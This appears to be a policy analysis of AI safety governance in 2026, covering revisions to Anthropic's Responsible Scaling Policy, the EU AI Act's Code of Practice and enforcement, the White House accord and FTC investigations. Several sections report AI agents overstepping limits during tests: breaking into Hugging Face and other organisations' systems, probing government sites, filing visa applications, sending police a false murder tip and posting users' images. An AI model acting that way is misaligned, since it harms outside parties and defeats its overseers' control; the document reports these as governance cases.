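Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) argues mainly that if a careful developer pauses while others carry on, the least careful ones set the pace, and the careful one loses its chance to do safety research on the best models. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that stopping "wouldn't actually help anyone", as Futurism reported. But Anthropic also wrote that this situation "has not yet arisen", so it changed its promise before any competitor had forced it to choose whether to pause.

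For biological weapons, for example, Anthropic still promises to keep the ASL-3 safeguards or better ones at the lower threshold. At the upper threshold, it now promises to apply protections at least that strong to more uses of its models, and to advise policymakers on the most worrying threats. It recommends that the whole industry meet a higher standard, with security that even well-resourced attackers would be unlikely to defeat, but it does not promise to meet that standard alone.

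Anthropic still promises to delay development and release in two situations:

- It has a clear lead, and no competitor will soon have a "highly capable" model. This promise ends when Anthropic no longer thinks it has a significant lead.
- Every competitor with such a model has strong safety measures, and Anthropic's are weaker.

Anthropic decides for itself whether either situation applies. "Highly capable" is also a very high bar, since it means a model that could fully automate, or dramatically speed up, the work of large teams of top researchers.

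In exchange, Anthropic promised to publish more. Every three to six months it will produce a Risk Report on its released models and on any internal ones that pose significant extra risk. The report will explain why it decided to go ahead with them. Anthropic will also publish a Frontier Safety Roadmap of goals and report whether it has met them. Outside experts will review the Risk Reports in some circumstances.

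### The case against the change, and for it

Critics complained most about trust. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argues that Anthropic broke promises people had relied on, making it harder to trust the company and for developers and governments to coordinate. He quotes Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong and says Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, had publicly told a critic that the conditions for pausing were "very clear".

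Anthropic had always reserved the right to revise the policy, which already had an exception for reckless competitors. These points only partly defend the change, because the old exception applied when another developer had reached a threshold first or was about to. Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic can now be the first to reach one.

Williams and Freund, researchers at the think tank GovAI, also worry that other developers who modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's may weaken their own and publish nothing extra in return. They fear, too, that the world has lost a possible warning signal. If Anthropic had paused, governments would have known that it took the risk seriously. Governments are less likely to react to a report in which Anthropic says the risk is too high and explains why it is releasing the model anyway.

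Even so, Williams and Freund came to accept the change after first reacting negatively. They doubted that Anthropic would ever have paused, and they preferred an honest policy to a promise the company would not keep. The old policy also gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so would trigger expensive safeguards or a pause. Mowshowitz and Habryka also thought it better to drop the pledge openly than to break it quietly.

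The two sides disagree more about how Anthropic had described its old policy than about whether it should have kept it. The critics have the better evidence about the description, since Hubinger's comments were public and written down. The change also shows a weakness in any pledge to pause, which is easy to keep while a company's models are far from the threshold. Anthropic withdrew its pledge, by its own account, before it reached the levels where keeping it would have been hardest.

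Version 3.0 also fits awkwardly with the Seoul commitments. Anthropic had promised in Seoul not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risks below its thresholds, with no exception for what competitors do. It did follow the rule that companies explain their changes in public, and gave more detail than most. A company can therefore keep the Seoul promise about transparency while weakening its safety policy.

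Anthropic has kept revising the policy. According to its updates page (Anthropic, 2026), version 3.1, from April, makes clear that the company remains free to pause whenever it thinks this appropriate. Version 3.2 gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee Anthropic, the power to request outside reviews of Risk Reports. This is an improvement because Anthropic previously had more control over when reviews happened. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), from July, still contains the conditions about competitors. It was the fifth version in under five months, so a customer who read the policy in February could easily be wrong about what it said by summer.

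### OpenAI rewrites its framework too

OpenAI said in August 2026 that it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework again, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). By then one of its unreleased models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and OpenAI thought another, Astra, might have reached its critical threshold for cyberattacks.

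Three months later, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reported that the company had paused some internal training and held back a model called GPT-6.1 Astra because it needed more time to meet its own safety standards. This is evidence against the strongest form of Anthropic's argument, since a leading developer stopped some work while competitors carried on. But it is one case, and it followed an embarrassing incident that OpenAI had to respond to, so it does not show that a company would pause for months because of a test result unknown to outsiders.

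### Did the commitments make frameworks normal?

Supporters can argue that the Seoul commitments should be judged by what companies did afterward. Three companies had frameworks when the summit began, and twelve had them ten months later. Some of the nine new ones might have written a framework anyway, as competitors and customers came to expect it, but so many published just before the deadline that the summit deserves some of the credit.

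The other part of the defence is that legislators needed a model to copy. Anthropic says the principles behind its policy and similar ones informed laws in California and New York and the EU's code of practice. It has an interest in saying so, but Williams and Freund agree that company frameworks served as a foundation for these rules. The California law's wording is also close to what companies had promised in Seoul. It requires large developers to write, publish and comply with a framework that covers how they define and assess their thresholds.

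Legislators may have copied a weakness of the Seoul commitments. The provision of the California law that METR quotes leaves developers to define their own thresholds, as the Seoul text does. The EU code is somewhat firmer because signatories must define measurable risk levels, including at least one that their model has not yet reached.

Legal deadlines also seem to have prompted companies to act after the voluntary promise had stopped doing so. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI published or updated fuller frameworks as American and European compliance dates approached. The institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, still found that the frameworks have "weak teeth", because some lack numerical thresholds, truly independent audits or clarity about who decides. It also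 asked Anthropic to reverse the change made in version 3.0.

Some companies now keep their voluntary framework separate from the one they write for regulators. OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework in May to explain how its practices fit the California law and the EU code. Its Preparedness Framework remains its main internal policy and includes practices that go beyond the law. Anthropic also has a separate compliance document. This separation lets a company loosen its voluntary promises without changing what it has told a regulator it will do.

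## The EU Code of Practice, a voluntary code backed by law

For developers of the most advanced models, the EU Code of Practice contains much of what companies promised in Seoul, including a written framework for severe risks. But the EU AI Act makes the underlying duties law, so since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to investigate and fine a company that neglects them.

### How signing connects to the law

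The act's rules for providers of general-purpose AI models began to apply on 2 August 2025, whether or not a provider had signed the code. The European Commission says in its questions and answers on the code that every provider must write technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the content it used for training.

Some models pose "systemic risk", which roughly means they are capable or influential enough to cause large-scale harm. The act presumes this of any model whose training took more than 10^25 calculations. Providers of models with systemic risk must also notify the Commission, test the models, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure.

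The act does not specify how much testing is enough, but the code gives part of the answer. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* describes the code as a voluntary tool that the Commission and the AI Board, a body of member-state representatives, have judged adequate for showing compliance. A provider that does not sign has to show compliance by other means, according to the Commission's *General FAQ*.

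Suppose two companies, Alder and Birch, both have models with systemic risk, but only Alder signs the code. Alder can show officials that it followed the code's steps, while Birch has to explain its own method and persuade them that it meets the same legal duties. If Alder then ignores the code, the Commission cannot fine it for breaking the code itself, but can fine it for breaching the AI Act. Alder would also have lost the easiest way to show that it complied with the act.

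The Commission also promises signatories less administrative work and more legal certainty. Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*, reported that signatories could expect less scrutiny and smaller fines, and that the US administration accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign. That accusation has some basis, because a company that refuses has to do more work to prove that it complies with the law. But Meta refused and did not lose the right to offer its models in Europe.

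The code has three chapters:

| Chapter | Who needs it | What a company does |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Transparency | All providers | Fills in a standard form that documents the model |
| Copyright | All providers | Adopts a policy for complying with EU copyright law |
| Safety and Security | Providers of models with systemic risk | Writes a risk framework, tests models, uses outside evaluators, guards against theft and reports serious incidents |

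The third chapter still lets a company set many of its own limits, but requires it to send its framework and a report on each model to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose AI.

### How the code was written

The AI Office called for participants in July 2024, and its first consultation drew almost 430 submissions, according to the European Commission. Nearly 1,000 people from companies, universities and civil society attended the online opening meeting on 30 September.

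The AI Office appointed 13 independent experts as chairs and vice-chairs of four working groups, and these experts, not companies, wrote the drafts by combining the comments. In the EU's 2018 expert group, by contrast, company staff were members and negotiated the wording.

| Version | Date | What the chairs drew on |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First draft | November 2024 | The consultation and a workshop with model providers |
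| Second draft | December 2024 | Working-group meetings, 354 written comments and provider workshops |
| Third draft | March 2025 | Further comments and meetings |
| Final code | 10 July 2025 | Comments on the third draft and more meetings |

Participants had little time to comment on the drafts. The European Commission's *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* gave them about two weeks, until 28 November 2024, and its *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* gave them a little under three weeks, until 30 March 2025. The AI Office had planned to present the final version in April but finished more than two months late.

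Model providers also met the chairs in separate workshops in each round. The European Commission explained that they were the code's "main addressees". They kept their places in the working groups, so they could comment twice. The workshops followed Chatham House rules, which let participants repeat what they heard but not reveal who said it. The AI Office promised high-level minutes to everyone in the wider process.

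Five of the 13 drafters (Yoshua Bengio, Matthias Samwald, Markus Anderljung, Céline Castets-Renard and Anna Katariina Wisakanto) now sit on the Scientific Panel that advises the AI Office, according to the European Commission's member list. They understand the text better than almost anyone, but the panel may have to advise on whether the code works, and five of its 60 members would then be judging their own drafting.

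### A risk that moved between drafts

Civil society groups disliked how the list of systemic risks changed between drafts. The first draft included large-scale discrimination, along with risks such as cyberattacks and help with biological weapons. Under the third draft, companies always had to assess four kinds of risk: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control over a model. It moved discrimination to a second list of risks that companies could consider.

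It is hard to establish who asked for this change. Digital-rights groups objected to it, so the request probably did not come from them. Model providers had an interest in a shorter list, but workshop minutes would record a company's request at most as an unattributed line. The chairs also had a legal reason to shorten the list, because the act defines systemic risk as a risk specific to the most capable models, and quite weak models can discriminate against job applicants. But the definition also mentions harm to fundamental rights, which include freedom from discrimination.

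The final code reversed part of the change. Companies must look for risks beyond the four, including risks to fundamental rights, but they have a lot of say in whether such a risk counts as systemic. When enforcement began, the Commission still named threats to fundamental rights among the risks that providers of the most advanced models must address, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026).

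### Complaints about access and about overreach

Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, two groups that track lobbying, complained in April 2025 that model providers had privileged access. Providers could talk to the chairs in small meetings, while most other participants took part through large online sessions, written comments and polls. The Commission answered that providers would have to apply the code and that everyone could read the minutes.

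This answer is partly reasonable, because a chair who wants to know whether a test is feasible has to ask the people who would run it. But providers had their first workshop before a draft existed, when it is easiest to influence a text. The European Commission announced the chairs' plan to invite civil society organisations and downstream firms, which build products on other companies' models, to further discussions only in March 2025, when the third draft was already out. High-level minutes also don't show which company asked for which change, so they are a poor substitute for attending the workshops.

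Companies complained that the code went too far. Joel Kaplan, Meta's head of global affairs, wrote in July 2025 that it created legal uncertainty for developers and contained measures far beyond the scope of the act. Google signed but said it was worried about departures from EU copyright law and about exposing trade secrets.

The complaint is partly right, since the code contains details that the act does not, such as deadlines for reporting incidents. But the code was meant to add detail, and a company that thinks a measure exceeds the act can decline to sign and meet its legal duty in another way. The Commission and the AI Board rejected the broader criticism when they confirmed the code as adequate on 1 August 2025.

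The companies failed to remove the copyright chapter or outside evaluation, and civil society groups failed to get discrimination back on the mandatory list. So the providers' extra meetings gave them more chances to argue but did not let them dictate the text.

### Who signed

By September 2026 the European Commission listed 21 full signatories.

| Position | Companies |
| --- | --- |
| Signed the whole code | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and 13 others |
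| Signed one chapter | xAI (Safety and Security) |
| Refused | Meta |
| Not on the list | Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek, among others |

xAI announced its partial signature on 31 July 2025, as Reuters' *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025) reported. It said that it supported AI safety but that other parts of the act and the code would harm innovation, and it called the copyright provisions overreach. It still has to comply with the act's rules on transparency and copyright, and has to prove this in some other way.

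The Commission's list had 28 names in April 2026. By September, eight companies had disappeared from it and one had joined. Most of the eight were small, and none was a major developer. The list does not include reasons for the changes.

Mistral AI signed the code, although it had been slow to act on purely voluntary texts, including the Seoul commitments and the Hiroshima framework. The code's legal backing may explain the difference, but a European company also has more reason than most to want good relations with Brussels. Meta refused to sign the code, which a regulator would use, after signing the White House and Seoul commitments, which no regulator could enforce.

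The Commission has since used the same method for a separate code on labelling AI-generated content, which also gives companies a way to show that they meet duties in the act. More than 180 organisations had signed the labelling code by August 2026.

### What changed on 2 August 2026

For a year, the act's duties applied to model providers, but the Commission could not enforce them. The Commission planned to rely on alerts from the Scientific Panel in the meantime, according to *EU Commission counts on scientific advisers to bridge AI models' enforcement gap* (Bertuzzi, 2025). The panel's experts began their terms only in 2026, so the Commission lacked this safeguard for at least the first five months. The AI Office spent the year helping providers prepare and holding "technical compliance dialogues" with them, according to WSGR Data Advisor (2026).

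On 2 August 2026 the Commission gained formal powers over general-purpose models. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, highlights three of them: evaluating models, restricting their access to the market and fining their providers. In full, the Commission can:

- demand documents and information
- evaluate a model itself
- require a provider to reduce a risk
- restrict a model, or have it withdrawn or recalled from the European market
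- fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher

A developer with a turnover below €500 million can be fined more than 3% of it, because the €15 million limit is then the higher of the two. With a turnover of €100 million, it could be fined up to €15 million, or 15% of its turnover. A developer with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million, or 3%.

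Providers generally have until 2 August 2027 to make models released before August 2025 comply with the EU AI Act.

The AI Office is also fairly small. In 2026 Agence Europe reported that about 40 of the office's 140 staff worked on AI safety. When asked whether the EU had the technical capacity to enforce its rules on advanced models, Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, pointed to support from the EU's cybersecurity agency and said that access to models would become mandatory in August where necessary. According to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026), the Commission does not want to rely only on what providers tell it and is building its own secure test environments.

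### The first requests and the incidents of 2026

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI providers. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives the date as 29 August, but that was a Saturday, so the earlier date is more likely.

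One set of requests went to developers of the most advanced models and covered security, outside evaluation and monitoring after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data and had not taken part in the informal dialogues. These companies received a legal request because they had stayed away. The OECD cannot send such requests, and a company that stays out of the Hiroshima framework gets no follow-up.

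The Commission then turned to OpenAI and Anthropic, whose agents had broken into other organisations' systems during tests that summer.

| Date in 2026 | Step |
| --- | --- |
| 2 August | The Commission's enforcement powers begin |
| 24 August | The AI Office sends its first requests for information |
| 9 October | The Scientific Panel holds a special meeting on loss-of-control incidents; the press reports that the Commission has demanded information from OpenAI and Anthropic |
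| 6 November | The AI Office sends both companies further questions |
| 24 November | The Commission has both companies' replies |
| Early December | Bloomberg reports that the Commission plans formal proceedings |

Both companies had first handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office judged the documents insufficient. Constantin (2026) reports this in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, citing Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), but did not verify it independently.

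The November questions were more specific. The Commission asked how many incidents there had been, whether they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed afterwards. According to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, it also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cited unnamed people who said that proceedings could begin in December or slip to January. A spokesperson said that the Commission had only sent requests for information and was assessing the replies. As of early December, just over four months into enforcement, such requests were the only formal steps against model providers that the Commission had confirmed. KultureGeek's *L'Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic* noted that the Commission had not imposed any penalty.

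### Whether the act covers a failed test

The Commission's case may depend on whether the summer's incidents fall under the act's exemption for research, testing or development work on a model before it reaches the market. Constantin reports that some lawyers think they do, because the agents escaped during tests.

The opposing argument is based on Article 55, which requires providers of models with systemic risk to assess and reduce risks that may come from developing a model, as well as from releasing or using it. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

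The exemption probably protects an unreleased model better than one that customers can already buy, because its wording covers work before release. It would be odd, though, if a developer had no obligations to Europeans when an unreleased model attacked a European company, but had to report the same attack by a model on sale. No court has decided the question. If the companies win, the code's safety chapter will still apply to released models, but the AI Office will find it much harder to supervise internal testing, where these incidents happened.

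Outside evaluation would not necessarily have prevented these incidents. Anthropic's model had real internet access because of a misconfiguration at Irregular, the company's testing partner, and it got into three organisations' systems, partly through weak passwords. The code asks companies to use outside evaluators, so the AI Office has a reason to ask how secure the evaluators' systems are.

### Reporting an incident under the code and under Hiroshima

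The first Hiroshima questionnaire covered only how a company handles incidents in general. The code's safety chapter, which is backed by law, commits companies to report each serious incident to the AI Office. The first report is due two to fifteen days after a company learns that its model was involved, depending on the harm. The limit for a serious cybersecurity breach is five days.

Suppose Birch has signed the safety chapter and learns on 3 March that one of its agents has broken into a hospital's servers. It has until 8 March to send the AI Office a first report. It must then send updates at least every four weeks until it resolves the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that. In its next Hiroshima report, Birch could truthfully describe its incident procedure without mentioning the break-in.

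| | Hiroshima question (first version) | EU code |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What the company describes | Its general procedure | Each serious incident |
| When | At least once a year | Within days, then until it has resolved the incident |
| Who can read it | Anyone | The AI Office and, where relevant, national authorities |
| Who can check it | Nobody checks the substance | The AI Office can demand documents and evaluate the model |
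| Possible result of a false answer | Removal from a list | A fine |

One advantage of the Hiroshima form is that its reports are public. A hospital choosing a supplier can read Birch's answers on the OECD's website, but has no right to see what Birch told the AI Office.

Even a legal duty to report incidents does not guarantee that a regulator knows about them. According to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), Virkkunen said that OpenAI and Anthropic had reported incidents, but that the Commission still lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She added that companies sometimes do not know what their own agents are doing. Under the code, a company's reporting deadline starts when it finds out about an incident, so a company that monitors its agents badly may report later than a careful one and still meet the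 deadline.

Civil society groups want the Commission to check more of providers' claims itself. In an open letter summarised by Uuk, The Future Society, CeSIA (a French AI safety organisation) and Pour Demain, joined by two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell, point out that the strictest duties depend on what providers declare about themselves. They ask the EU to build the capacity to verify claims such as test results and computing power used, and to fine providers or remove models from the market if necessary.

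The two systems could also support each other. *Bridging frameworks* (Ségerie and Salter, 2026) reports that CeSIA compared version 2.0 of the Hiroshima form with the EU's rules and found that 80% of the questions concern topics the EU rules cover. It rated 58% of those questions, or a little under half of the whole form, as strong or partial matches. A company can therefore reuse evidence it prepared for the EU in its Hiroshima report. The AI Office could compare a company's public Hiroshima report with its confidential filings and ask about any contradiction. This would check the Hiroshima answers, which the OECD does not do, but only for companies that offer models in the EU.

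## The 2026 White House accord and the move towards binding rules

By August 2026 the European Commission had the legal power to demand documents from AI developers, while the United States had no comparable federal statute. That summer, AI agents made by two leading American developers got into other organisations' systems, and the White House responded with another voluntary agreement.

### The incidents

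In July 2026 OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face during a test. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its models had entered the systems of three organisations during tests, in incidents going back to April. In September OpenAI disclosed that its agents had also probed US government websites, and paused training of its latest models. On 8 October Anthropic told the State Department that a model it was testing had submitted 20 visa applications, none of which officials processed. The next day Philadelphia's police revealed that an Anthropic agent had sent them a false tip about an unsolved murder in July. The police complained that Anthropic had taken two months to tell them, according to Lianhe Zaobao's *White House accuses Anthropic model of deception on government websites*. Anthropic replied that the newly disclosed incidents had very little effect in the real world.

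The US government already had a voluntary scheme for checking advanced models before release, which the president had ordered in June. Officials discussed it with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and others at the White House on 4 August but kept the rules private, which made smaller developers unhappy (Nolan, 2026, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*). In September a coalition asked the administration to publish the rules. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) argues that Congress needs to see them to write a law, and that the public should be able to oversee how the government reviews models.

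### What the six companies signed

On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Jensen Huang of Nvidia, Greg Brockman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI. "Super intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI in general, and an executive order issued the same day directs federal agencies to use the term, so the accord is not limited to future systems more capable than people.

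The text fits on one page, and Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quotes most of it. Each company commits to four "layers of controls and audits":

1. **Internal controls.** The company monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during both training and deployment. The controls cover areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and should ensure that models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways".
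2. **An internal team.** Its staff make sure that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. **An external auditor or evaluator.** This independent body assesses whether the controls are "operating as intended".
4. **A board committee.** Independent directors receive reports from the internal teams and the auditors, and see that the company acts on them.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. They wrote that "over time, it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", and that they would follow the steps whether or not a law required them.

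Nobody can enforce the accord in court. Trump called it "morally binding" (CBS News, *Trump and major AI executives sign "morally binding" voluntary controls*, 2026). In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) summed up the terms as "press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves".

Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reported that on 4 October Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy, led by Clayton. Three other officials lead it with him, including Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency. The Force has 120 days, until about 1 February 2027, to report on AI's risks and opportunities. It has also taken on following up the accord with the companies, but the accord contains no penalties.

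### How the accord compares with the 2023 commitments

| | 2023 commitments | 2026 accord |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Companies | 16, including Amazon and Microsoft | Six, including xAI, which did not sign in 2023 |
| Precision | Eight commitments, which researchers could split into 30 indicators | Four layers, with no test methods or risk thresholds |
| Stage covered | Mainly the release of powerful new models | Training and deployment |
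| Publication | A report on every significant new model | None promised |
| Checking | Outside experts help test models, but nobody checks whether companies keep the promises | An outside auditor checks the company's controls |
| Consequence | None | None, though a board committee is supposed to see that problems get fixed |
| Duration | Until regulations cover the same issues | No end date |

The 2026 accord has stronger checks than the 2023 commitments, in which no company promised to let an outsider examine whether its safeguards worked. The accord also covers training, which matters because the summer's incidents happened during tests, not in products customers were using.

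But the auditor reports to the company's own board, and the company does not promise to publish the findings. Outsiders scored the 2023 commitments using what companies had published. They could use the same method to learn whether a company has an auditor and a board committee, but perhaps not what the auditor found.

The auditor also has no fixed standard to audit against. Kumari points out in *US AI accord* that the accord does not set up a common government-appointed auditor or a single way of testing. Suppose Birch, the invented company that spends one afternoon on testing, signs up and writes down a control: "one engineer tries dangerous requests before each release." An auditor could find that the engineer does exactly this and truthfully report that the control is operating as intended. An ISO 14001 auditor at least works from a standard that the factory did not write.

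The accord's promise on hacking is its easiest part to test, because an outside organisation will sometimes notice a break-in. But a company promised controls meant to prevent hacking, so it could still reply that it had such controls and that they failed.

The accord may also reach fewer companies than its wording suggests. The signatories wrote about every company "training and deploying frontier models". Few companies train such models, but many deploy them. The law firm Crowell & Moring, in *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), leaves open whether deployers will adopt the accord.

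### From October to December

The administration moved away from pure self-policing within ten days. After Anthropic's disclosures to the State Department, the Super Intelligence Force announced on 9 October that every AI company must immediately disclose incidents involving its models and repair the harm, as first reported by Curi, Caputo and Fried (2026) in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*. The Force described disclosure as a national security obligation, not an optional step, but specified no penalty or means of enforcement, according to Aydogan (2026) in *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure*.

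In the United States, an official announcement does not normally create a legal duty unless a statute backs it. A company that ignored this one would risk angering the government and perhaps losing its contracts, but it would not face an obvious fine. "Immediately" is also vague, since it sets no number of days and leaves unclear when the period begins.

On 3 December the Force met the signatories, including SpaceX as the owner of xAI, and agreed dates with them. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) lists the dates.

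| Date | What the companies agreed |
| --- | --- |
| 31 December 2026 | Form the internal team and hire an external auditor |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a process for putting the internal controls in place |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| 31 January 2027 | "Aim to" have the independent board committee meet to review compliance |

The accord's dates make it easier to check. From 1 January, anyone can ask each of the six companies to name its auditor. Oddly, the companies will hire auditors a month before they have to settle the standards the auditors will use. That could work if the auditors help to set demanding standards, but if the companies write them alone, the auditors will have little say in what counts as good enough.

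The signatories need three months to hire an auditor, which suggests that they promised at least something new. A common criticism is that they did not. AI Central's newsletter piece *Incumbent Advantage* claims that every leading developer already has safety teams, outside evaluations and board oversight. Most of them probably had something similar to this audit, such as outside testers who examined one model at a time, but not an auditor for the company's controls as a whole.

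The companies' regular meetings carry a legal risk. Competitors can agree on common standards to make their audits easier to compare, but they may break antitrust law if they agree to slow development. According to Crowell & Moring, plaintiffs have already filed antitrust suits alleging that AI companies coordinated to "pace" development. Those suits give the companies' lawyers a reason to keep the joint standards narrow.

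### What companies offered and asked for

Two of the signatories had publicly offered more than the accord contains. Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, called for embedded evaluators, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and international cooperation. Embedded evaluators are outside testers who work inside a developer and have continuing access to its models. Outside testers more often get limited time with a nearly finished model, too late to catch an agent that misbehaves in an internal test months earlier.

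Anthropic committed to embedded evaluators without waiting for its competitors, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to match it. The accord, by contrast, sets no minimum level of access, and a company can choose an auditor that visits once.

Reuters reported on 9 September that OpenAI was also pushing for mandatory national safety rules, and the company had published a blueprint for a federal framework by June. The blueprint's main requirements include outside audits, comparable transparency reports, tests for severe risks and a "procurement gate", under which the government would buy only from companies that comply. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a critique from the Institute for Security and Technology, calls the blueprint "a sequence with unstated prerequisites", arguing that its requirements depend on other things that have to exist first. An audit, for example,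 needs a standard and people qualified to apply it.

AI Central is sceptical of companies that ask to be regulated. It argues that if Congress later made the four layers law, the signatories would comply from the first day, while smaller companies and developers who release their models openly would have to pay for teams, auditors and committees they lack. It also reports that Ferguson has described the large developers' safety campaign as a way to lock out competitors. The dispute over the government's private rulebook gives this argument some support, since the largest companies took part in the discussions and some smaller ones did not know the rules.

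The accord places no burden on anyone outside it, which weakens this argument. A company that mainly wanted to burden its rivals would have little use for a voluntary agreement. AI Central answers that the value lies in the sentence about codifying the steps later. That is possible, but Congress would have to copy the accord into law, and it could also exempt small firms. Senator Elizabeth Warren attacked the accord from the other side, calling it "a recipe for disaster".

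The favourable reading is that companies want binding rules because of competition. A company that pays for slow, careful testing on its own may lose customers to one that does not, while a law makes all of them pay. Anthropic made much the same argument when it dropped its pledge to pause, so its request for outside rules is at least consistent. Zuckerberg similarly praised the accord for being industry-wide. In a post that appears in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), he called it "a significant positive step" that the leader of every major American lab had committed to controls and audits.

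A company can have both motives, and its public statements are poor evidence for telling them apart. Its response to a particular bill is better evidence. OpenAI dropped its opposition to California safety bills in September, and a state law, unlike the accord, can bind the company. This only partly supports the favourable reading, because the change came after incidents that had embarrassed OpenAI. A company may also prefer national rules because they could replace stricter state ones.

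### Deceptive promises and the Federal Trade Commission

A voluntary promise can have legal force if a company lies about keeping it, because US law bans deceptive business practices. Roughly, a company breaks the ban if its claim or omission is likely to mislead a reasonable customer about something that would affect the customer's choice.

Suppose Birch signs the accord and tells customers on its website that an independent auditor has approved its safety controls. It has never hired one. The case against it would go roughly as follows:

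1. The FTC demands Birch's contracts and finds no auditor.
2. It argues that customers chose Birch partly because of the claim.
3. It obtains an order that forbids Birch to repeat the claim and may require outside checks for years.
4. If Birch breaks the order, the FTC can seek fines.

The FTC usually cannot fine a company for a first deceptive claim of this kind, so the order matters more than the initial finding. The order also makes Birch's voluntary promise a duty it can no longer drop.

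The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) was already investigating AI companies when they signed the accord. On 30 September, an FTC official confirmed that the agency was looking into leading developers and the evaluator METR (Capelouto and Gold, 2026, *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR*). The investigation began before the Hugging Face attack became public.

On 14 October the FTC sent OpenAI and Anthropic civil investigative demands, a kind of subpoena that helps it gather evidence before it decides whether to sue. An FTC spokesperson confirmed them to CBS News, as its *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026) reported. Curi (2026), in *Scoop*, gave the known scope, citing a person familiar with the matter:

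- Each demand is more than 50 pages long.
- The FTC wants documents about security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies.
- It is looking for possible violations of consumer-protection law.
- It plans to make top executives testify, and to send demands to other AI organisations later.

The request for marketing materials fits a deception case, because the FTC could compare what a company told customers about safety with its internal records. Demands to evaluators may discourage some non-profits from examining a developer, if doing so brings a subpoena. But the accord relies on outside auditors, and somebody needs to be able to check them too.

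Consumer-protection law is hard to apply to the summer's incidents because most of the organisations affected were not customers. Hugging Face and the Philadelphia police had not bought anything because of a safety promise. The FTC can also act against unfair practices, but it must then show substantial harm to consumers. It has previously acted against companies that failed to take reasonable steps to protect customers' data, according to The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic subpoenaed by FTC over AI safety incidents and consumer harms*. AI Central reports that OpenAI's agents posted users' images to public hosting sites without the company's knowledge. An incident like that would be much closer to those earlier cases.

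Ferguson has suggested a more direct remedy, which is to make developers liable for harm when they instruct agents in security tests and the tests end in hacking. This liability would cover victims who are not customers and would not depend on what the developer had promised.

States can also bring deception cases. On the same day as the FTC's demands, eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI under consumer-protection laws, alleging that it misled users, including children, about ChatGPT's safety. Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures* describes both actions. The states' case concerns the chatbot's users and not the escaped agents, which again shows that this kind of law works best when a company has misled its users.

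Deception law is also hard to apply to loosely worded promises, such as most of the 2023 commitments. A company can reduce its legal risk further by promising nothing, or by withdrawing an inconvenient promise before breaking it. If the FTC wins a case over a broken safety pledge, other companies' lawyers may advise them to keep their pledges or to make fewer.

### What the state laws take over

A statute solves this problem because a company cannot avoid a legal duty by staying silent. Several states have turned parts of voluntary practice into law.

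| Law | Voluntary practice it builds on | What the law adds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| California's 2025 law on frontier developers, SB 53 | Publishing a frontier safety framework, as companies promised in Seoul | A duty to follow it; reports of critical incidents to the state, usually within 15 days; fines |
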